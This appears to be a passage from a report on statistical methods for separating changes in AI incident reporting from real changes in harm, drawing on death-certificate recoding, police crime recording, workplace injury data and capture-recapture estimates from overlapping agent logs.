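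Few AI regulators will have as many as 200 incidents. If only 12 fell in the overlap period and nine met the new rule, the factor would still be 0.75, but the plausible range would be 0.47 to 0.91. With so few cases, it makes more sense to judge each old incident individually.

A factor close to 1 doesn't prove that the new rule made little difference. If the rule excluded 50 of the 200 incidents and added 50 others, the factor would be exactly 1 even though a quarter of the incidents had changed. The factor would also have a margin of sampling error of about 10% either way, under the formula that Miniño and Anderson give for death records in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*.

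A change in the mix of incidents can distort the series more than sampling error does. Suppose 2027 had 100 severe incidents, all of which met the new rule, and 100 minor ones, only half of which did. The 2028 count of 180 could then reflect very different numbers of severe and minor incidents.

| | Severe incidents | Minor incidents | New-rule count | True old-rule count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
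| 2028, if minor incidents became more common | 60 | 240 | 180 | 300 |
| 2028, if severe incidents became more common | 150 | 60 | 180 | 210 |

The factor of 0.75 gives 240 in both versions of 2028, but the true rise was 50% in one and 5% in the other. Both true counts are outside the range of 220 to 260, because the confidence interval is valid only if the mix stays the same. Using separate factors, 1 for severe incidents and 0.5 for minor ones, would give the right answer in each case. But each factor would be estimated from fewer incidents, and the factor for minor incidents could also change.

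### Recoding American death certificates

The United States has long built such factors because it changes its disease classification every decade or two. For deaths from 1999 onwards, it replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases with the tenth. The new revision changed both the list of diseases and the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate mentions several.

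*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how the National Center for Health Statistics measured the effect of the change in revision on cause-of-death counts. The centre took 1996 death certificates already coded under the ninth revision and coded them again under the tenth. The preliminary results covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total. For each cause, the centre divided the number of deaths under the tenth revision by the number under the ninth to get a "comparability ratio", which is a bridging factor.

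Pneumonia changed the most among the leading causes of death on the old list. It often develops because of another illness, such as a stroke, and the new rules assigned more of those deaths to the other illness. The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982. Recorded deaths from them fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%.

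Even a ratio very close to 1 can matter in a large dataset. The overall ratio for cancer was 1.0068. In Miniño and Anderson's example, the age-adjusted cancer death rate is about 200.8 per 100,000 people in both 1998 and 1999 before the ratio is applied. Applying the ratio raises the 1998 rate to 202.7, which shows a small but statistically significant fall in cancer mortality.

The calculation uses a separate ratio for each age group, such as 0.98 for people aged 25 to 34 and 1.02 for those aged 85 and over. The new rules attributed more cancers to HIV, which may explain the lower figure for young adults. CDC's *Health, United States* warns that an overall ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex, since the causes of death differ between groups.

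A factor can go out of date quickly, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. The ninth revision put many deaths from Alzheimer's-type dementia in a separate category, presenile dementia, while the tenth counted nearly all of them as Alzheimer's. Based on deaths in 1996, the ratio of Alzheimer's deaths under the tenth revision to those under the ninth was 1.55. Over the next two years, deaths coded as Alzheimer's rose by 6% and those coded as presenile dementia by 32%. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio was at least 1.69 by 1998 and might be as high as 1.9 by 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 figures would have missed about 3,000 deaths and made the next year's rise look too large.

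A factor also depends on how officials interpret the new rule. The factor for motor vehicle accidents was initially 0.85, because the new revision required a certificate to make clear that a *motor* vehicle was involved. American officials then decided that any vehicle accident on a road counted, and the factor rose to 0.98. If an AI regulator published new guidance after an overlap period, it might need to judge the incidents from that period again.

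The centre generally withheld ratios based on fewer than 20 deaths, and many categories of AI incident would have too few cases to meet that standard. But its method had the great advantage of requiring no extra work from doctors, because their certificates already described the illnesses in enough detail for the centre to apply a different rule later. Software handled about 80% of the 1996 certificates, and staff had to code most of the others by hand. The final file contained new codes for more than 99% of deaths.

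### Changes in police recording

Recoding works less well when a rule changes whether a record exists. Police figures for England and Wales went through both kinds of change within five years.

In April 1998 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, revised the rules on which offences police counted. *Crime in England and Wales* (Simmons and Dodd, 2003) gives totals for the following year of 4.48 million crimes under the old rules and 5.11 million under the new ones, an increase by a factor of 1.14. The factor was 1.01 for vehicle crime but 1.83 for violent crime, partly because the new rules included common assault. The overall factor would therefore have been almost useless for studying violence.

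The National Crime Recording Standard, which took effect nationally in April 2002, was harder to allow for. Many forces had recorded a crime only after satisfying themselves that it had happened, and the standard required them to rely more on the victim's account. Statisticians couldn't recode a crime that an officer had never recorded, so for most offences they compared the number of recorded crimes with the number of incidents police had logged. If the public reports the same number of incidents but police record more of them as crimes, recording practice has probably changed. Most forces couldn't supply incident numbers for vehicle theft, so the statisticians used another method for that offence.

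They estimated that the standard had raised recorded crime in 2002/03 by 10% overall, with increases of 23% for violence against the person and 3% for domestic burglary. They could then compare the adjusted figures with the British Crime Survey, which asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police.

| Change from 2001/02 to 2002/03 | Police figures | Adjusted police figures | Victim survey |
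|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | +7% | −3% | −2% |
| Violent crime | +22% | +2% | Stable |
| Domestic burglary | +2% | −2% | +1%, not significant |
| Vehicle theft | −1% | −9% | −5% |

The adjustment brings the figures for all crime and violent crime much closer to the survey, but it overshoots for vehicle theft. The survey is an imperfect check because it leaves out crimes against businesses and its respondents report on the previous 12 months, so its results describe a period about six months earlier than the police figures. The very close match for all crime may be partly luck.

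The survey also asks victims whether they told the police, which provides another check. Simmons and Dodd estimated that the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 62% in the year to September 2001 to 70% in the following year. That alone would raise recorded crime by about 13%, reasonably close to the estimate of 10%. The share of crimes that victims reported had hardly changed since 1997, so greater willingness to go to the police is unlikely to explain the rise in recorded crime.

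The factors work less well over a longer period. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of the British Parliament, ministers accepted estimates that the 1998 change raised recorded crime by 14% and the 2002 change by 10%, or about 25% together. The police total rose by 30% between 1997/98 and 2002/03, so adjusting for both changes leaves a rise of about 3.5%. The survey found a 25% fall over roughly the same period. Differences in coverage may explain some of this gap. Police had also been recording a growing share of reported crimes since 1995, and a factor for a single rule change may not capture that gradual trend.

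Recording practice then moved in the other direction. The Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015) describes official estimates that police recorded just over 90% of reported crimes at the peak in 2003/04, and later only around 70%. A fall of that size would reduce recorded crime by 22% even if the public experienced and reported as much crime as before. According to the same paper, inspectors found that police recorded only 81 of every 100 crimes they should have in the year to October 2013. A factor estimated when the standard was new would have been badly out of date by then.

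AI companies' reporting could drift in the same way. They might report more incidents out of caution in the first year of a law, when nobody knows how strictly the regulator will enforce it, and fewer once they learn what they can leave out. A regulator could check for this each year by comparing a random sample of company logs with the reports it received. The results would also be useful for regression and capture-recapture, two statistical methods for separating changes in reporting from changes in harm.

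### What an AI regulator could record

An AI regulator could follow the example of death certificates and collect the facts of an incident as well as its legal category. If companies report only whether damage exceeded $1 billion, nobody can later use those reports to count incidents above $500 million. Reporting an approximate figure would solve this, and companies unsure of the cost could choose from a few broad ranges. They could also report how many people were hurt and whether the incident happened during testing or public use.

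Categories based on current technology are especially likely to need revision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed before the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They propose a common reporting template, which would make data from different regulators easier to combine. Under the EU's AI Act, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. A shared incident number would help identify duplicates and take a company seconds to enter.

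Each record should also show which version of the rule applied and which criteria the incident met. The regulator's software could add the version automatically. Companies should tick every criterion that applies, not just the first. Suppose 30 reports list only a cybersecurity breach, and the legislature later removes breaches from the definition. If some of those incidents also injured people, they should stay in the series, but a form that recorded only one criterion wouldn't show which ones.

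Companies may object to ticking a box such as "loss of control" because it adds to the legal risk of reporting. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking companies what happened and having its own staff decide which criteria applied, but the staff would need enough technical knowledge to do so.

An overlap period takes little extra work when a new rule is wider than the old one. If California extended SB 53 to near misses, it could ask companies on the reporting form whether each incident would also have qualified under the original definition. The answers would continue the old series, even if the original count were too close to zero to produce a usable bridging factor. An overlap is more of a burden when the new rule is narrower, because companies must keep filing reports that the legislature no longer wants. In the invented example, they would report 50 extra incidents over a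 year. This is probably worthwhile for a regulator that intends to publish trends for a decade, but a shorter overlap may be enough if incidents are common.

Exposure data is harder to collect. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can count tasks or hours of use from its billing records, but a developer that releases its models for download can't see how people use them. Usage figures are also commercially sensitive, so a regulator might have to keep them confidential and publish only a rate for the whole industry. Task counts can be hard to compare over time, because AI agents now complete tasks that would take a skilled person days. A million tasks in 2026 may involve far more activity than a million in 2024. Recording both tasks and hours of operation would make this change visible.

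Confirmed zero returns, in which a company states that it had no reportable incidents, take little work when few companies are involved. Monthly returns from the 106 companies on NHTSA's list would mean up to 1,272 forms a year, but quarterly returns from ten frontier developers would mean only 40. Large developers in California already have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so they could add the statement to those. Companies should also state how they looked for incidents. "No incidents found in automated checks of 2 million agent runs" is much more informative than "no incidents", and also gives the regulator an exposure figure.

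## Separating a change in safety from a change in reporting

A regulator can keep the same definition of an incident and still publish a misleading trend, because detection and reporting can change. A bridging factor doesn't help, because it corrects only for changes in the definition. Analysts can instead look for a break in the trend, compare companies that the rule covers with those it doesn't, use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both, or work out the range of changes in safety consistent with what they know. All four methods need information that the official count doesn't contain.

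### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before a rule and compares it with what happened afterwards. The usual regression for counts is

**log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)**

Here t is the month, T is the month in which the rule took effect, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The analyst estimates a, the starting level; b, the old trend; c, the jump at the rule's date; and d, the change in slope after it. The analyst also adds the logarithm of exposure as an "offset", a term whose coefficient isn't estimated. The regression then describes a rate, such as reports per million tasks, so growth in use alone doesn't look like an increase in danger.

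Suppose b is 0.02, c is 1.1 and d is −0.03. Before the rule, the reporting rate per million tasks grew by about 2% a month. It roughly tripled when the rule took effect (e^1.1 ≈ 3), then fell by about 1% a month. A year after the rule took effect, the rate was about 2.1 times what the old trend would have produced (e^(1.1 − 0.36)).

The jump doesn't show whether systems became safer. Under the counting identity, c is the sum of the logarithms of the changes in events, detection and reporting. More data would estimate that sum more precisely but would not separate the three changes.

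Treating the jump as reporting and the change in slope as safety can be badly misleading, even though companies can start filing forms overnight but need time to fix their products. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* fits this kind of regression to yearly injury rates in Turkey. Before the law, recorded injuries were falling by about 65 per 100,000 workers a year. When the law took effect, the rate immediately jumped by 584 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval, 393 to 775), then rose by about 258 a year. By 2019 it had reached 2,864, compared with 627 in 2012. A safety law is very unlikely to have made work more than four times as dangerous, so most of the rise was probably due to reporting, and much of it appeared in the slope.

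### The fall in recorded American workplace injuries

The best-known dispute of this kind is about American workplace injuries. Employers log injuries and illnesses under rules set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers to produce national figures. Recorded cases fell from 6.8 million in 1992 to 4.4 million in 2003. Officials presented the decline as evidence of safer workplaces, but in 2007 two occupational health researchers attributed 83% of it to changes in OSHA's record-keeping rules.

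They used a variant of the method in which software searches for the years when the slope changed, without using the dates of the rule changes. The software found two breaks. Recorded cases fell by 0.5% a year from 1992 to 1994, by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2000, and by 8.3% a year from 2001 to 2003. The researchers linked the first break to OSHA's decision to collect logs mainly by mail, which gave employers less reason to expect on-site checks of their logs. They linked the second to a new rule that narrowed the definition of a recordable case in most respects.

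The 83% comes from a simple projection. If the 1992 to 1994 trend had continued, cases would have fallen by about 400,000. They fell by 2.4 million, and the researchers attributed the other 2 million to the rules.

That projection depends on a slope estimated from three years of data, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.05% to +2.05% a year. At the lower end, cases would have fallen by about 2 million without the rules, and the rules would account for less than a fifth of the decline. At the upper end, cases would have risen without the rules, so the rules' effect would be larger than the observed decline.

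The date of the second break is also doubtful. The researchers thought the new rule already applied to injuries from 2001, because employers submit each year's figures early in the next. But Wiatrowski, an economist at the Bureau, writes in *Occupational injury and illness* (2004) that the old series ended with the 2001 data and that employers followed the new rules throughout 2002. Recorded cases fell by nearly 8% between 2000 and 2001, so the new definition can't explain that part of the decline. The recession that began in 2001 may explain some of it.

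The injury rate shows no obvious jump in 2002 either. It was 6.1 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2000, 5.7 in 2001 and 5.3 in 2002. The new rule may still have affected the rate, because some of its changes worked in opposite directions and could have offset each other. Employers no longer had to record a cut that needed only a butterfly bandage, but they had to record a stick from a possibly contaminated needle even if nobody treated it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* that the 2002 figures are not comparable with earlier ones and that the survey was not designed to measure the rule's effect. Employers kept only one set of records, so there is no period with data under both rules.

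Figures that OSHA's rules don't govern provide the strongest support for the researchers' argument. American emergency departments treated an estimated 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003, while employers' recorded cases fell from 6.2 million to 4.4 million. Emergency departments see only some injuries, mostly acute ones, but a real fall in injuries as large as the recorded one would probably have reduced their cases too. A large part of the recorded decline was probably a change in reporting, but the 83% figure is much too precise.

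### Time series of AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues applied a similar approach to 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had "starred", or bookmarked, eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for changes in public attention.

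The raw count surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards earlier, in March 2022. The paper also tested the effects of particular policies and found that adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. Later measures such as the EU's AI Act had no effect or were followed by increases. The paper concludes that rules work when they apply to a platform that can remove content.

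This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The database contained very few deepfake incidents in 2020, so a handful of news stories could have produced the apparent fall. The adjusted figure can also fall when a tool gains stars, even if the number of incidents stays the same. And because people may search for "deepfake" more often when deepfakes do more harm, adjusting for public attention may remove some of the real increase along with the effect of publicity.

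An analyst also has to choose the date of the break before seeing the results. *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) examines whether published machine-learning papers mention legally protected types of data, such as health records, and how this changed around the time privacy laws were introduced. By default, it dates a law to the year it was adopted or entered into force, which puts the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, two years before organisations had to comply. The earlier date may be right for measuring changes in behaviour, because companies often prepare early, but the later date is usually better for compulsory reports.

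Their data also have the same weakness as an incident count, because the researchers could see only the types of data that authors named in their abstracts. If a privacy law made authors more careful about what they wrote, the use of sensitive data would appear to fall even if the models used just as much of it.

### Comparison groups

Many things can change in the month a rule takes effect. A developer may release a more capable model, or a famous accident may make everyone more alert. Difference-in-differences tries to remove such influences by comparing companies under the rule with companies outside it:

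**effect of the rule = (after ÷ before, covered companies) ÷ (after ÷ before, other companies)**

Suppose reports from covered companies rise from 50 to 144, a factor of 2.88, while voluntary reports from other companies rise from 40 to 60, a factor of 1.5. The rule then appears to have multiplied reports by 2.88 ÷ 1.5 = 1.92. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same factor without the rule, and that the rule did not affect the other companies.

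The 1.92 is still an effect on reports, not on safety, because only the covered companies had a new duty to report. To isolate the effect on safety, an analyst needs an outcome measured the same way for both groups. Insurance claims might work. If claims against covered companies fell from 100 to 90 while claims against the others rose from 100 to 120, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75, which suggests the rule prevented about a quarter of the harm that leads to claims.

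A rule can affect even a separate measure. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) cites earlier research which found that state laws making it harder to claim workers' compensation reduced injury reports in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey by 10%, although the survey has its own definition of a reportable injury. Some employers apparently assumed that an injury that didn't qualify for compensation didn't belong in the survey either. An AI company might also stop telling its insurer about incidents that a new law no longer requires it to report.

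This method works poorly for the largest AI developers because they sell the same models almost everywhere. If California's law leads a developer to add a safeguard, the developer will probably add it for customers in Texas too. If harm then falls by 20% in both states, the comparison gives 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the law appears to have had no effect even though it reduced harm. Comparing the businesses that use AI has the same problem, since Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers.

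Comparing developers with each other isn't much better. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), only twelve frontier developers have published a safety framework, and both California and the EU have imposed duties on how developers revise these documents. Developers that have never published one are likely to differ from the twelve in many other ways, including their size and what their models can do. With only twelve companies, one bad release could also dominate the result.

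Laws about the use of AI offer better comparisons. An analyst could compare employers covered by New York City's hiring law with similar employers in other cities, though companies that recruit nationally might change their practices everywhere.

Analysts can also compare types of incident within the same companies. NHTSA's 2025 order stopped requiring reports of some minor robotaxi crashes but still required a report whenever an air bag deployed. Suppose air bag crashes rise from 50 to 60 after the change, while reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi fall from 80 to 48. If both types of crash would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the agency would have received 96 reports of these minor crashes under the old rules, so the new order halved the count. An analyst can then divide later counts by 0.5 to make them comparable with earlier ones. This estimate would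 be wrong if robotaxis had also become better at avoiding minor crashes but not serious ones.

### Capture-recapture

Comparison groups show how one count changed relative to another, but not how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate the size of a wild animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Analysts can similarly use the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither list.

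Suppose a regulator has a list of 60 incidents and a public database has 40, with 12 incidents on both. The regulator therefore knows about 12 of the 40 public incidents, or 30%. If it also knows about 30% of all incidents, its 60 must come from a total of 200:

**estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200**

The two lists contain only 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the estimate implies that another 112 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is so small. Chapman's estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives 191, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 120 to 265.

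The calculation makes four main assumptions. Both lists must draw on the same set of events, so an analyst has to remove public incidents that the regulator's rule doesn't cover. Every incident must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. The analyst must match incidents across the two lists correctly, because missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 267. The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other.

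AI incident lists probably aren't independent. A company may report an incident because a journalist has found out about it, and a fatal accident is likely to appear on both lists. Statisticians measure this dependence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that an incident is on one list if it is on the other with the odds if it isn't. Independence corresponds to an odds ratio of 1. The lists of 60 and 40 then imply very different totals:

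| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 144 |
| 1 | 112 | 200 |
| 3 | 336 | 424 |
| 5 | 560 | 648 |

The simple formula therefore underestimates the total when the same incidents tend to reach both lists and overestimates it when they tend to reach only one. Overestimation might happen if companies reported to the regulator mainly when they hoped to avoid publicity. An analyst can't tell from two lists alone which row of the table is right, and needs a third list or some other evidence.

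A constant bias would matter less for a trend, but a new rule can change the dependence between the lists. Suppose there are 200 incidents both before and after a rule, and one list always contains 60 of them and the other 40. Before the rule, the lists are independent and share 12 incidents. Afterwards, the regulator starts publishing its reports, journalists write about them, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 3. The lists now share 20 incidents, so the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120, and incidents appear to have fallen by 40% although only the publicity has changed.

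Boden and Ozonoff used the method to check American injury statistics by matching workers' compensation claims in six states with injuries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for 1998 to 2001. Assuming the two sources were independent, they estimated that the compensation systems had missed over 180,000 injuries that kept people off work, the survey had missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. But they expected an injury recorded in one source to be more likely to appear in the other, because the same employer often deals with both systems and a worker who never tells a supervisor will rarely appear in either. When they assumed dependence with an odds ratio of 5, the estimates rose to more than 450,000 injuries missing from the compensation systems and 610,000 missing from the survey.

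Reporting also varied widely between states. Assuming independence, the survey captured an estimated 76% of eligible injuries in West Virginia but only 51% in New Mexico, although both states used the same federal guidelines. An AI regulator shouldn't assume that a reporting rate measured in one place applies in another.

### Why outsiders can't match the reports

Boden and Ozonoff could match individual cases because they had access to names, dates of injury and employers in both systems, under strict confidentiality rules. Outsiders won't be able to match California's incident reports this way, because they will see only totals. If they know that the lists contain 60 and 40 incidents but not how many are on both, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 40. The estimated total could then be as low as 60, with no upper limit.

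California's Office of Emergency Services could match its own reports with a public database and publish how many incidents appear in both, only in its reports, and only in the database. It could do this without naming any company. If the official count is zero in the first year, the method would not work, because the overlap would also be zero and the formula divides by the overlap.

Company filings have limits as a substitute for confidential reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told American investors, but it matches each incident to a type of risk in a company's filing rather than to a description of the same event. The matches therefore can't serve as the overlap in a capture-recapture estimate. The filings also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

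Capture-recapture is more promising inside a company, where engineers can match records exactly. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether overlapping logs could reveal how many actions by AI agents had gone unrecorded. The logs came from the software that ran the agents, the systems that received their commands, and the changes the agents left behind. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down parts of the logging system, while a separate program kept the true count.

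The 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems. Counting all 23 as failures reduces the success rate from 97% to 90%, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. Without the record of what had changed by the end of each run, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The agents' software and the receiving systems tended to lose the same actions, so those two sources alone could not reveal what both had missed.

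Other tests showed that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, actions that left no trace in the final record were 20% more likely than others to go missing from the logs. The interval then contained the true number less than a fifth of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so its width did not reveal the problem. Matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, also caused large errors when agents performed similar actions many times. An engineer would have to check how the logs work, because an estimate can look reasonable and still be wrong.

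These results concern actions, most of which are harmless. But a company that knows its logs omit 30% of its agents' actions also knows that its monitors can't detect incidents among that 30%. That would help put an upper limit on the detection rate.

### Bounds on the true change

An analyst who can't estimate a reporting rate may still be able to give a plausible range for it. In the invented example from the start, reports rose from 50 to 144 when a reporting rule took effect. Suppose the analyst believes that before the rule, companies reported 20% to 50% of the qualifying incidents they knew about, and that afterwards they reported 60% to 90%.

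| | Reports | Reporting rate | Qualifying incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 50 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 to 250 |
| After the rule | 144 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 160 to 240 |

Detected incidents could have fallen by as much as 36%, from 250 to 160, or risen by as much as 140%, from 100 to 240. The analyst therefore doesn't know whether they went up or down, although reports nearly tripled. In the original example, detected incidents fell by 4%, from 200 to 192.

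The range is wider still for all incidents, including those nobody noticed. If companies detected 40% to 60% of incidents before the rule and 50% to 70% after it, and the share of incidents within the definition stayed the same, the true change could be anything from a 63% fall to a 188% rise.

These bounds are wide, but they show what evidence would settle the question. Reports rose by a factor of 2.88, so detected incidents fell only if the reporting rate rose by a larger factor. Because a reporting rate can't exceed 100%, if companies reported more than about 35% (1 ÷ 2.88) of the incidents they detected before the rule, then detected incidents must have increased, whatever the reporting rate was afterward.

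Audits can narrow the range. Suppose inspectors examine a random sample of company records and estimate that companies reported 22% to 28% of detected incidents before the rule and 70% to 80% after it. The change in the number of detected incidents is then between a 21% fall and a 15% rise. Detected incidents may have risen or fallen, but the inspectors have ruled out a large change in either direction.

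Bounds can also be wrong, because they depend on assumed ranges and people tend to choose ranges that are too narrow. If companies had actually reported only 10% of incidents before the rule, the true starting figure would be 500, far outside the analyst's range. An analyst should therefore explain where each range came from and show how the bounds change when it is wider.

Checking reports against independent records could give better ranges, and workplace safety again offers a model. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* examined whether Michigan employers obeyed a duty, introduced in 2015, to report work injuries that put someone in hospital. Hospitals keep records whether or not an employer files a report, so researchers can look for admissions that employers should have reported. AI regulators could similarly check whether companies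 reported incidents that come to light in lawsuits or insurance claims. The resulting reporting rate would apply only to incidents serious enough to produce a claim, which companies may report more reliably than others.

### Which method suits which data

Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent", and most available data will support only one or two of these methods.

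| Data | Most suitable method now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash reports | Monthly time series, with air bag crashes as a comparison | NHTSA doesn't collect mileage |
| California's self-driving collision reports | Time series with miles driven as the offset | One company's arrival or exit can shift the whole series |
| News-based incident databases | Time series, for large changes only | New laws also attract news coverage |
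| New York City hiring audits | Comparison with employers elsewhere | National employers may change their practices everywhere |
| SB 53 incident reports | Bounds | Confidential reports and a likely count of zero |
| A developer's own agent logs | Capture-recapture | Logs may lose the same records |

Self-driving cars are the best place to start, because companies have reported crashes for years and some also report their mileage. News-based databases require much more caution. Abraham and colleagues classified each month by phase of risk, such as rapid expansion, first using the AIID's self-driving incidents and then using California's mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A regression on news reports could therefore show precisely when coverage changed and reveal almost nothing about harm.

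Bounds are useful for SB 53 even if the first official count is zero. A zero count would put the upper limit at about three incidents a year if developers detected and reported every qualifying incident, and at about 12 if they detected and reported only a quarter of them. Auditing developers' records would improve that limit far sooner than waiting for enough annual figures to fit a trend.
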